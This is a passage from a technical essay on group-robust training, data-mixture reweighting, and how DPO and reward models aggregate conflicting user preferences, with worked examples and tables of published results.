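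Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide neural networks. They also show that a little L2 regularization doesn't help. If the training loss still falls below a small value $\varepsilon$, the network's predictions differ from those of ordinary training by at most an amount proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. To make a difference, the penalty has to be strong enough to visibly worsen the fit to the training data.

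These proofs assume linear or extremely wide models and very long training. Language models can't predict the next word of ordinary text with certainty, so their pretraining loss never gets near zero, and their fine-tuning is often short. We should therefore expect weights to keep working for much of their training, as they did in Google's speech recognizer, where the sampling weight made a large difference to people with speech disorders. Weights are more likely to stop working in classifiers and reward models that train for many epochs on a small dataset.

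### A game between the model and the weights

Fixed weights require the developer to decide in advance how much each group should count. Group DRO instead adjusts the weights during training, to minimize the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta\, \max_g\, L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$. We can think of this as a game. One player sets weights $q_g$ that sum to one, trying to make the weighted loss as large as possible, and the other adjusts the model to make it small. After each round, the weights change to

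$$q_g^{\text{new}} = \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.4 and 0.9. With $\eta = 1$, the numerators are $0.5 \times e^{0.4} \approx 0.75$ and $0.5 \times e^{0.9} \approx 1.23$, so the new weights are about 0.38 and 0.62. The model then takes a training step on the reweighted loss. If the losses stayed the same for another round, the weights would become 0.27 and 0.73.

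These formulas don't include the number of people in each group. If error were the loss, lowering atypical users' error from 40% to 39% while raising typical users' error from 10% to 39% would improve the group DRO objective, even though the average error would triple. Typical users' error doesn't affect the objective until they become the worst-served group. Trade-offs this bad are unusual in real models, so we need to look at experiments.

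### What group DRO gained and what it cost

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested it on three datasets in which a shortcut works for most examples:

- In Waterbirds, 95% of the land birds and water birds appear on a matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.
- In CelebA, the hair-color task, few of the blond people are men (1,387 images out of 162,770).
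- In MultiNLI, the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the smallest group consists of 1,521 examples where the second sentence contains such a word but does follow.

The table gives the accuracy for the worst-served group, followed by the average. For weighted sampling, the researchers drew equally often from every group.

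| Dataset | Ordinary training | Weighted sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 / 97.0 | 88.0 / 95.1 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 83.3 / 92.9 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 / 82.8 | 64.8 / 81.2 | 77.7 / 81.4 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Sagawa and colleagues call the drop in average accuracy small, and it is small compared with the gains, but the average error on Waterbirds more than doubled, from 3.0% to 6.5%.

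The averages also understate what the larger groups lost. Blond men make up less than 1% of CelebA, so even a 41-point gain for them adds only about a third of a point to the average. If they were the worst-served group under ordinary training, everyone else's accuracy must have fallen by at least 2.4 points, which is negative spillover.

It also counts against the curb-cut argument for making models rely less on familiar patterns. In Waterbirds, the familiar pattern is a good clue for typical birds, and a model that stops using it loses accuracy on them. Similarly, a chatbot that relied less on familiar phrasing might guess intent less accurately when the phrasing is familiar. Typical users would benefit later, when they phrase something unusually.

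Weighted sampling did worse on MultiNLI than ordinary training, even for the worst-served group. The model fitted the smallest group's training examples very closely, which made it worse on the other groups. Group DRO can avoid this because it reduces a group's weight once that group's loss is low. Sagawa and colleagues prove that for a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, some fixed set of weights always gives the same solution as group DRO. For the non-convex losses of neural networks, there may be no such weights.

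### Why it needed strong regularization

With standard settings, group DRO improved worst-group accuracy substantially only on Waterbirds, where it rose from 60.0% with ordinary training to 76.9%. On CelebA, both methods reached 41.1%, and on MultiNLI they were within a point of each other.

This happens for the same reason that importance weighting fails. Both kinds of training fitted at least 99% of the training examples in every group. When every group's training loss is near zero, the largest loss is too, so there is almost no loss left to reduce in the game. The models did badly on blond men in the test set because what they had learned from 1,387 examples didn't carry over to new ones.

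Sagawa and colleagues therefore made the L2 penalty on CelebA 1,000 times as strong as usual, so that the model could no longer fit every training example. Ordinary training then did poorly on the small group, with a worst-group accuracy of 37.8%, while group DRO reached 86.7%. Stopping training early worked about as well as strengthening the penalty.

Small groups still had a larger gap between training and test accuracy, so the researchers tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. The smaller the group, the more this raises its loss. On Waterbirds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered the average from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, the model did better on water birds on land but worse on the much larger group of land birds on land. A developer can catch this by checking every group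 on held-out data, if the smallest groups have enough held-out examples for a reliable estimate.

### Simpler methods that do nearly as well

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with discarding data until all groups were the same size, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds. They used the same three datasets and CivilComments, where the task is to recognize toxic comments. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% with ordinary training, 78.8% with the reduced data and 80.5% with group DRO, which took seven times as long to train.

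Nearly all of group DRO's advantage came from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0%, compared with 68.9% for training on the cut-down data. The differences on the other datasets could be due to chance. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that MultiNLI differs because its shortcut helps with only a small share of the examples, so balancing the groups does little to discourage the model from using it. Their main comparison covers only worst-group accuracy, so it can't show whether discarding 95% of the data lowers accuracy for the larger groups more than group DRO does.

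Ordinary training also did far better here than in the earlier experiments by Sagawa's team, with a worst-group accuracy on CelebA of 79.7% rather than 47.8%. For each method, the later researchers tried 50 combinations of settings and chose the combination with the highest worst-group accuracy on held-out data. This tuning may account for about three quarters of the gain that group DRO seemed to bring on CelebA.

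Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that ordinary training already teaches a network most of what it needs. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched backgrounds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on normal test images, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer, which turns the learned features into an answer, put too much weight on the background.

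Their remedy is to train normally, discard the last layer and fit a new one on a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. The table again gives worst-group accuracy, then the average:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |

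The worst-group results are close to those of group DRO, except on MultiNLI, where they are three points lower. If the same holds for language models, a developer might need only a modest amount of data from atypical users at the end of training. But the average fell on all four datasets, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, so this method would make results worse for typical users too.

The method may also work less well outside these benchmarks. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined it on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can help the worst-served group but is still vulnerable to misleading patterns.

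### When nobody has labeled the groups

All of these methods need group labels for at least some of the data, but people rarely tell a chatbot that they have ALS or are writing in their second language. One workaround, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, treats the examples it gets wrong as a stand-in for the small groups, and trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

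In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, this method reached an average worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, barely more than ordinary training. Sampling equally from each class, such as blond and not blond, needs no group labels for training and reached 76.2%. Even these figures depend on group labels in the held-out data that the researchers used to choose settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer who can label only a few hundred users by group should therefore probably use those labels for evaluation.

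Just Train Twice has another weakness when applied to preference data. The examples its first model gets wrong include misclicks as well as unusual requests, and the second model is trained repeatedly on both.

Group labels don't solve the noise problem either. Suppose a fifth of one group's preference pairs are mislabeled at random. Even a perfect model of that group has an average loss of about 0.50, because it can't predict the errors. If another group has clean labels and a loss of 0.10, the noisy group's weight grows by a factor of 1.5 relative to the other in every round at a step size of 1. After ten rounds, the noisy group has 98% of the weight, and more training can't lower its loss. GR-DPO has the same problem because it uses the same method with DPO losses.

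A common remedy is to subtract the loss of a reference model trained on the same data. If the reference model's loss on the noisy group is also 0.50, the *excess loss* is zero and the group gets no extra weight. But the reference model may also do badly on a group because it had too few examples from them, or because their preferences conflict with the majority's. Their excess loss would also be low, so the method would give them little extra weight. Excess loss directs training toward what the reference model learned, which may not include everything that could be learned.

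### Choosing the mix for a language model

The best-known use of excess loss is in choosing pretraining data. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, worked with the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources or "domains", such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model on the default mix.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, using excess loss over the reference model, and record the average weight of each domain.
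3. Use those averages as the data mix for a much larger model, which then trains in the ordinary way.

They used small models with 280 million parameters to choose the data mix for a model with 8 billion. On a set of question-answering and word-prediction tasks, the larger model reached the accuracy of one trained on the default mix in 2.6 times fewer steps and finished 6.5 points ahead. More surprisingly, it predicted text better in all 22 domains, including those whose share of the data had shrunk. Scientific papers from arXiv went from 10.5% of the mix to 0.4%, and the model still predicted their text better.

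Xie and colleagues hypothesize how this can happen. A model needs few examples to learn either very predictable text or very unpredictable text, since for the latter it does about as well as it can by spreading its guesses widely. Shifting data from both to the domains in between would therefore do little harm, and what the model learns there would carry over to both.

This looks like the strongest case so far for reweighting that helps everyone, but the extra weight didn't go to small or unusual sources in general. Ordinary web pages gained by far the most, rising from 11% to 61%. Some small sources also gained (YouTube subtitles went from 0.4% to 5%), while others shrank. If web pages count as the typical data, most of the spillover was from typical data to specialized domains. The default mix was also hand-picked, so the gain everywhere may be due as much to a weak default as to group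 DRO.

The weights were also more useful than the model that group DRO trained. In the table, lower log-perplexity means better prediction, and the last column counts the domains in which each model beat the default mix:

| Model size | Training | Average log-perplexity | Domains improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | Default mix | 2.32 | – |
| | Group DRO directly | 2.27 | 19 of 22 |
| | New mix, ordinary training | 2.13 | 22 of 22 |
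| 1 billion | Default mix | 1.87 | – |
| | Group DRO directly | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| | New mix, ordinary training | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |
| 8 billion | Default mix | 1.64 | – |
| | New mix from 280-million-parameter models | 1.40 | 22 of 22 |

At 1 billion parameters, training directly with group DRO made the model worse in every domain, including any it was meant to protect. Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because the method reweights the loss instead of changing how often each domain appears. Whatever the cause, developers who want to use group DRO on a language model have reason to use it to choose the data and then train normally.

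### Attempts to reproduce and replace DoReMi

Later results have been less impressive. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains. Every existing mixing method, including DoReMi, did worse than equal sampling on at least one combination, by up to 6.9 points of perplexity.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to the methods' assumptions about how training on one domain affects the others. DoReMi's update rule in effect treats data from one domain as affecting only that domain's loss. Yet Xie's team explain their results by transfer between domains, which the rule leaves out. Chen and colleagues propose a replacement that estimates these cross-domain effects during training. It beat equal sampling on all six combinations, though only by 0.27 points on average.

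*DataFlex* (2026) describes new implementations of DoReMi and of ODM, a method that adjusts the mix continually during training. The original code for neither could reproduce results at the scale of these tests. The researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 6 billion and 30 billion tokens. The table shows how log-perplexity changed compared with the natural mix, so negative numbers are improvements:

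| Domain (natural share) | DoReMi, 6B | DoReMi, 30B | ODM, 6B | ODM, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages (54%) | −0.17 | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.13 |
| C4 web pages (29%) | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| GitHub (4%) | +0.78 | −0.19 | +0.06 | −0.91 |
| Books (4%) | −0.12 | −0.12 | −0.17 | −0.58 |
| arXiv (3%) | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| Wikipedia (3%) | +0.45 | −0.23 | +0.15 | −0.50 |
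| Stack Exchange (3%) | +0.39 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.47 |

With the smaller budget, DoReMi helped the two largest domains and made three small ones much worse, the reverse of what we would expect from a method built to protect the worst-off. With the larger budget, it helped the small domains and barely changed the large ones. ODM tended to give small domains more weight, and at 30 billion tokens this brought them large gains with almost no loss on the two collections of web pages, one of which improved.

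That last column is encouraging, but some of the underlying numbers are strange. With the natural mix, log-perplexity on arXiv papers was 3.51 after 6 billion tokens and 4.54 after 30 billion, although more training should have lowered it. Unless the two tests used different text, some other factor affected these runs. Every model scored 25–26% on general knowledge, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions, so those scores can't settle the matter.

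Other replacements no longer protect the worst-served domain. RegMix, as *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, trains many small models on different mixes, fits a regression that predicts performance from the mix, and uses the mix with the best predicted performance. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) compares RegMix with DoReMi and a Bayesian method on models of 1 billion parameters. RegMix put 87% of the weight on web pages and 2% on Wikipedia. The Bayesian method averaged 48.50% accuracy across a set of tasks, compared with 48.22% for RegMix, and needed less than 1% as much computation to find its mix. The paper also reports that DoReMi's weights swung back and forth during training. Since such different methods finished only 0.3 points apart, the exact mix probably matters little to average accuracy, which is all this comparison measures.

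### Weights in the fine-tuning of larger models

Fine-tuning is closer to how a developer would use feedback from atypical users. *DataFlex* includes tests in which each example's weight depended on its current loss. The pretrained model Qwen3-14B scored 72.2% on general knowledge after this kind of fine-tuning, compared with 69.5% after training on randomly selected examples and 68.3% before any fine-tuning. On difficult math problems, it scored 59.6% with the weighting and 58.8% in both other cases. Llama 3.1 70B's general knowledge score rose from 70.2% before fine-tuning to 72.4% after it, but some of that gain may come from fine-tuning of any kind.

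These results suggest that reweighting can still help large pretrained models on ordinary questions. They don't show that the improvement comes from extra weight on *hard* examples, because the software offers several rules for turning losses into weights. The weights also applied to individual examples, not to groups of users, so the results are weak evidence about small groups.

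## What does one model learn when users want different things?

Reweighting can help a model find the right answer for a neglected group, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement over the necklace question, where some people want the 356-word reply and others want the 53-word one. If a developer pools their choices and trains one model on them, the model learns a single ranking of the two replies. That ranking can differ from the one that would serve users best on average, even with unlimited data.

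### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose 80% of users prefer answer A by one unit and 20% prefer answer B by five, in the units of the Bradley-Terry model. Typical users then choose A 73% of the time, and atypical users choose B 99.3% of the time. On average, users are better off with B, because A's average advantage is negative:

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 5 = -0.2$$

But if each comparison comes from a random user, A wins more often:

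$$P(A \succ B) = 0.8\,\sigma(1) + 0.2\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.007 \approx 0.59$$

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled choices scores A higher by about 0.35, because that is the lead that predicts a 59% share.

The problem is that choices have a ceiling. Someone who already picks B 99.3% of the time can't pick it much more often, however much more they want it:

| How strongly the 20% prefer B | A's average utility minus B's | Share of choices for A | A's lead in the pooled fit |
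|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | +0.6 | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| 5 units | −0.2 | 58.6% | 0.35 |
| 50 units | −9.2 | 58.5% | 0.34 |

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use a similar example and trace the bias to how the pooled fit implicitly weights users. They show that, under some simplifying assumptions, it weights each user by how unpredictable that user's choices are. The weight is $p(1-p)$ averaged over the pairs, where $p$ is the chance that the user picks the first answer. For the two answers here, the weight is 0.197 for a typical user and 0.007 for an atypical one, so the typical user counts about 30 times as much.

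DPO's extra weight on pairs that the model orders wrongly doesn't correct this. At a lead of 0.35, each choice of B gets 1.4 times the weight of each choice of A, which only offsets B being chosen less often. DPO can also turn the small lead into near certainty. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives either answer equally often, the model that best fits the pooled data gives A 97% of the time. Training toward average utility would give A only 12% of the time.

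A developer who knew all this could multiply the loss on atypical users' comparisons by a little over 1.9, enough to put B first. Atypical users would gain five units each and the average would rise, but the other 80% of users would lose one unit each. GR-DPO would produce a tie, because any lead for one answer raises the loss of the group that prefers the other.

These calculations use the consistency of people's choices as an imperfect measure of how much they care. Someone may pick British spelling every time but hardly mind American spelling. Someone with strong preferences who clicks carelessly will look like someone with weak ones.

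### When there are more than two answers

For a single pair of answers, the pooled fit follows the majority of choices, as *Differential Voting* (2026) points out. With more answers, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random user prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the Borda result for a reward model with unlimited comparisons and complete freedom to score each answer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that it also holds for DPO.

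Because the alternatives come from the dataset, the ranking depends on which other answers the developer happened to include. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, two equally large groups value three answers as follows:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average. When answer 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset and the other two are equally common, DPO ranks answer 2 first. If answer 3's share rises to 4%, DPO ranks answer 1 first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

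Borda count can also favor a compromise that few people want. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally common types of reader. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, but the medium summary narrowly wins the Borda count. A chatbot trained on the necklace choices might similarly write 200 words for people who wanted 53 or 356.

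The same sensitivity appears in real opinions. Shirali and colleagues estimated group preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 of them, changing the mix of alternatives could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. On a question about how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle, "not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but the option ranked first by Borda count was no political group's favorite.

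*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that this kind of averaging will smooth away rare but important preferences. It warns that even a large subgroup can lose out if averaging dilutes a style the subgroup strongly prefers.

### What anonymous choices can't reveal

More data of the same kind won't solve the problem in the 80/20 example. In a second population where everyone prefers A by 0.35, people would also choose A 59% of the time, so a dataset with one anonymous comparison per person would look the same for both populations. Yet B is better on average in the first population, while A is better in the second. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward without information about who made which choice.

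Aouad and colleagues get around this with an assumption about how preferences vary. Their sign estimator looks for scores that put as many pairs as possible in the order users chose, and ignores how far apart the scores are. It minimizes the average of

$$-(2Y-1)\,\operatorname{sign}\big(u(x_1) - u(x_2)\big)$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the user chose $x_1$ and 0 if the user chose $x_2$, and $u$ is the score. The standard loss also tries to match how lopsided the choices are on each pair, and mixed preferences distort that information.

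The assumption is that preferences are symmetric, so for everyone who likes an answer more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority of choices then always agrees with average utility. But a small group with strong preferences makes the population asymmetric. In the 80/20 example, A wins 59% of choices, so the sign estimator picks A too.

The sign estimator did better than the standard method in a simulation with more varied preferences. Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions, and used GPT-4o-mini to estimate which of two chatbot replies each would prefer. Over 43,834 pairs, the standard method disagreed with the true average preference about 12% of the time, and the sign estimator about 8%. The sign estimator also beat a method that sorts users into groups, even though the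 simulated preferences weren't exactly symmetric.

The method is easy to adopt because it needs no new data and changes only the loss. However, its proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes eight times as many. A language model supplied all the preferences in the simulation, so the results are weaker evidence about real minorities than about the method's statistical properties.

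### Learning who chose what

Shirali and colleagues ask for a little more information, namely two choices that the developer knows came from the same person. In the population where everyone prefers A by 0.35, 34% of people asked twice pick A both times. In the 80/20 population, 43% do, so the developer can now tell the two populations apart.

Their correction to DPO uses such links to estimate $V$, the variance between users in how much better they find one answer than the other. It then predicts the share of choices as

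$$\sigma(h) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\sigma''(h)\,V$$

where $h$ is the difference in implied reward, $\sigma''$ is the second derivative of the logistic function and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In a small simulation with three equally common groups, ordinary DPO favored a compromise, and the correction moved it toward the answers with the best average reward.

In the 80/20 example, the correction moves A's lead in the wrong direction. With $\alpha = 1$ and training that starts from the reference model, the lead grows from 0.35 to about 0.55. The variance shows that users disagree but not which side feels more strongly.

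With a label from every type of user on every pair, a developer can recover the true average. The trick is to train only on pairs where all the labels agree. Take panels of four typical users and one atypical user:

- All five choose A with probability $0.731^4 \times 0.007 \approx 0.19\%$.
- All five choose B with probability $0.269^4 \times 0.993 \approx 0.52\%$.

Unanimous panels therefore favor B by a factor of 2.7, or one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale. Dividing by the five panelists gives B's true average lead of 0.2. But only about seven panels in 1,000 are unanimous, so 5,000 judgments produce about seven usable labels. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the language model directly, such as DPO, can't avoid this waste. With more than three types of user, any such method's loss function must ignore every pair on which the types disagree if it is to reliably find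 the best average policy.

They tried the unanimous method on Llama 3 8B with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The trained model's ordering of responses matched the true average preference in 71.7% of test cases, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DPO on anonymous labels. For a separate reward model, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To get each training label, they kept resampling the three types' choices until all three agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

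A less demanding method is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores, weighted by population share, and use that average to relabel the data for DPO. In the 80/20 example, this gives −0.2, the right answer. The developer has to know each rater's type and, unless the groups can share information, needs enough data from every type.

If nobody knows the types, the developer can ask each person the same question repeatedly. In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study this for people who compare chatbots. They prove that the number of repeats needed grows only logarithmically as the smallest gap in average utility shrinks, so halving the gap adds a roughly fixed number of repeats. One of their methods chooses the number of repeats at random for each person and needs only a constant number on average.

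That number can still be large when preferences are strong. One of their estimators gives a person who picks A in $W$ of $d$ repeats a score of $H_W - H_{d-W}$, where $H_k = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1k$ and $H_0 = 0$. With three repeats, the lowest score is −1.8, so the method can't register a preference of five units for B. In the 80/20 example, B comes out ahead only after about 40 repeats per person. The proof also assumes that each repeat is an independent choice, but people remember what they said last time.

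Existing data fall far short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that an early 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

### Choosing among answers that are all alike

Even a developer who gets enough feedback from the right people will learn nothing about a preference if none of the candidate replies satisfies it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If both candidates are secular, the developer can't learn from a religious user's choice between them which kind of reply that user prefers.

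To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among prepared answers to everyday requests. The answers differed along two dimensions from research on values. One runs from "traditional" values (religion and tradition) to "secular-rational" values (reason and social change). The other runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to "self-expression" values (individual autonomy). People within each country varied widely. When 21 language models were tested on the same requests in English, their answers leaned almost entirely toward secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell within the models' range.

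Developers usually get candidate answers by sampling several times from one or more models. In sets of four made this way, 15% contained a traditional answer and 30% a survival answer, averaged over the models. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, the shares rose to 60% and 53%.

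They then tested whether varied candidates help a model learn, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of about 27,000 comparisons in which 1,500 people judged model answers. They trained separate models to favor each of the four values, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method). With ordinary candidates, the trained models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. This was true even when the candidates were PRISM's own answers, which came from 21 models. With negatively correlated candidates from a single model, win rates rose to about 70–90%. These candidates helped with the common values as well as the uncommon ones.

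The experiment didn't test for a curb-cut effect, though the results resemble one. GPT-4o, rather than people, chose the preferred answer in each pair, and it also judged the trained models. On hand-labeled pairs, it was right 86% of the time for one dimension and 78% for the other. More importantly, the researchers trained on each value separately, so no model had to serve people with opposing values. The results are good evidence that developers should offer more varied answers, but they don't show that feedback from religious users improves a model for secular ones.

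The researchers also used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators, who were separate from the survey participants. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, and at least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts. Developers can therefore link choices to individuals and see where people disagree. If they pool the data, though, the more varied candidates will also change the Borda ranking, because each answer is compared with different alternatives.

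### Does it help to keep disagreement in the data?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used human ratings throughout their training data. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot answers about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

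Some of the differences were between demographic groups. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than white participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness. The researchers trained separate versions of seven models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on different groups' ratings, and GPT-4o-mini scored the models' outputs from 0 to 1. Training on women's feedback rather than men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. Training on liberals' rather than conservatives' feedback raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on white rather than Black participants' feedback raised it by 0.046.

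These numbers show whose feedback moved the models closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard for a good answer, not which group gives better feedback. The researchers didn't ask members of any group whether the model trained on their ratings served them better, or whether the other group's model served them worse.

Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement. The effects are changes in toxicity relative to the untrained models:

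| Training labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater at random | −0.146 |
| Unanimous ratings only | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries a useful signal. Dataset size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, although the paper doesn't report how many training pairs each method produced. Keeping every rating gives 5,475 labels, while majority voting gives one for each of the 1,761 answers. But averaging also gives one label per answer, and it achieved 95% of the reduction.

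Averaging also merges the minority's view into a single number, so its success is evidence against the idea that preserving minority views made the difference. A simpler explanation is that an average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating. With three raters and a five-point scale, there is often no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. Majority voting then amounts to picking one rater at random, and the two methods did have almost the same effect.

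The poor result for unanimous ratings may well be due to dataset size, since only about 260 answers remained. The result doesn't contradict Shirali's theory, in which unanimous labels work because each panel includes every type of user and data is unlimited.

Keeping all the ratings did not visibly reduce general ability. On 1,000 general knowledge questions, the seven models' average accuracy rose by 0.1 points with all ratings and fell by 1.0 points with majority votes, but either change could be due to chance.

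### One shared model or one for each user?

All the fixes so far still produce one answer for everyone. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that this is the wrong goal, because the average user it serves may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want careful caveats, a model trained on pooled feedback will tend to be direct with everyone. A person whose preferences on tone, length and formality are all in the minority gets answers that fit poorly on all three.

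Gârbacea describes personalization as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that users with minority preferences gain and nobody else loses. The 80/20 example supports this as long as the system knows who it is talking to. Each number is the benefit of getting the preferred answer instead of the other one:

| Policy | Typical user | Atypical user | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for everyone | 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
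| B for everyone | 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Each user's preferred answer | 1.0 | 5.0 | 1.80 |
| The same, with 10% of users misidentified | 0.9 | 4.5 | 1.62 |

Even a system that misidentifies one user in ten does far better on average than either shared answer. But typical users do slightly worse than they would if everyone got A, so the change is no longer a Pareto improvement. The system also has the least evidence for identifying new users and people whose preferences resemble nobody else's.

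The case for a shared standard is that people need to know what to expect from a system and regulators need to be able to audit it. If a chatbot behaves differently for every user, an auditor may never see the behavior that harms someone. Shirali and colleagues add that a single policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Personalization also requires detailed profiles, which a company could use to manipulate people or tell them only what they already believe. Gârbacea accepts that these dangers are serious but replies that pooled training has a homogenizing effect, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

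Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization" in response to the demand for shared standards. A system would adapt its style, length and level of detail freely, but would adapt on value-laden topics only with safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy and protection against harm would be the same for everyone. This works well for the necklace question, because the length of one person's answer doesn't affect anyone else.

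A defender of shared standards can reply that somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Ali's raters disagreed about toxicity as often as about the other qualities. If the rules on harm must be the same for everyone, a developer has to combine those conflicting judgments into one, and a majority with mild preferences can again outvote a minority with much more at stake. Personalization therefore leaves fewer questions that need a common answer, but they include some of the most contentious.

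## Can feedback from one group improve predictions for another?

Adapting a model to a small group takes feedback from its members, who may supply only a few dozen preference pairs. If they share some tastes with everyone else, a developer could use the larger group's feedback to model the shared tastes and the small group's pairs to model only the differences. The small group's pairs might also improve predictions for typical users, though few experiments test this.

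### Telling the model which group is asking

GR-DPO, developed by Ramesh and colleagues, trains one language model for everyone but adds the user's group to the prompt, as in "Opinion of people in Nigeria on: ...". Two groups can then disagree without giving the model contradictory examples. Training minimizes the DPO loss of the worst-served group:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

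where $D_g$ holds the preference pairs from group $g$. Plain DPO instead averages over all pairs, and weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's size makes all groups count equally.

Say that 80% of the pairs come from typical users, whose loss is 0.30, and 20% from atypical users, whose loss is 0.60. A possible change to the model would raise the first loss to 0.40 and lower the second to 0.55:

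| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Weighting by inverse group size | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| GR-DPO | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Only GR-DPO favors the change. It works by gradually shifting weight toward groups with high accumulated losses, as group DRO does.

To limit the cost to the average user, Ramesh and colleagues also offer a compromise:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g) + \chi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, D_g)$$

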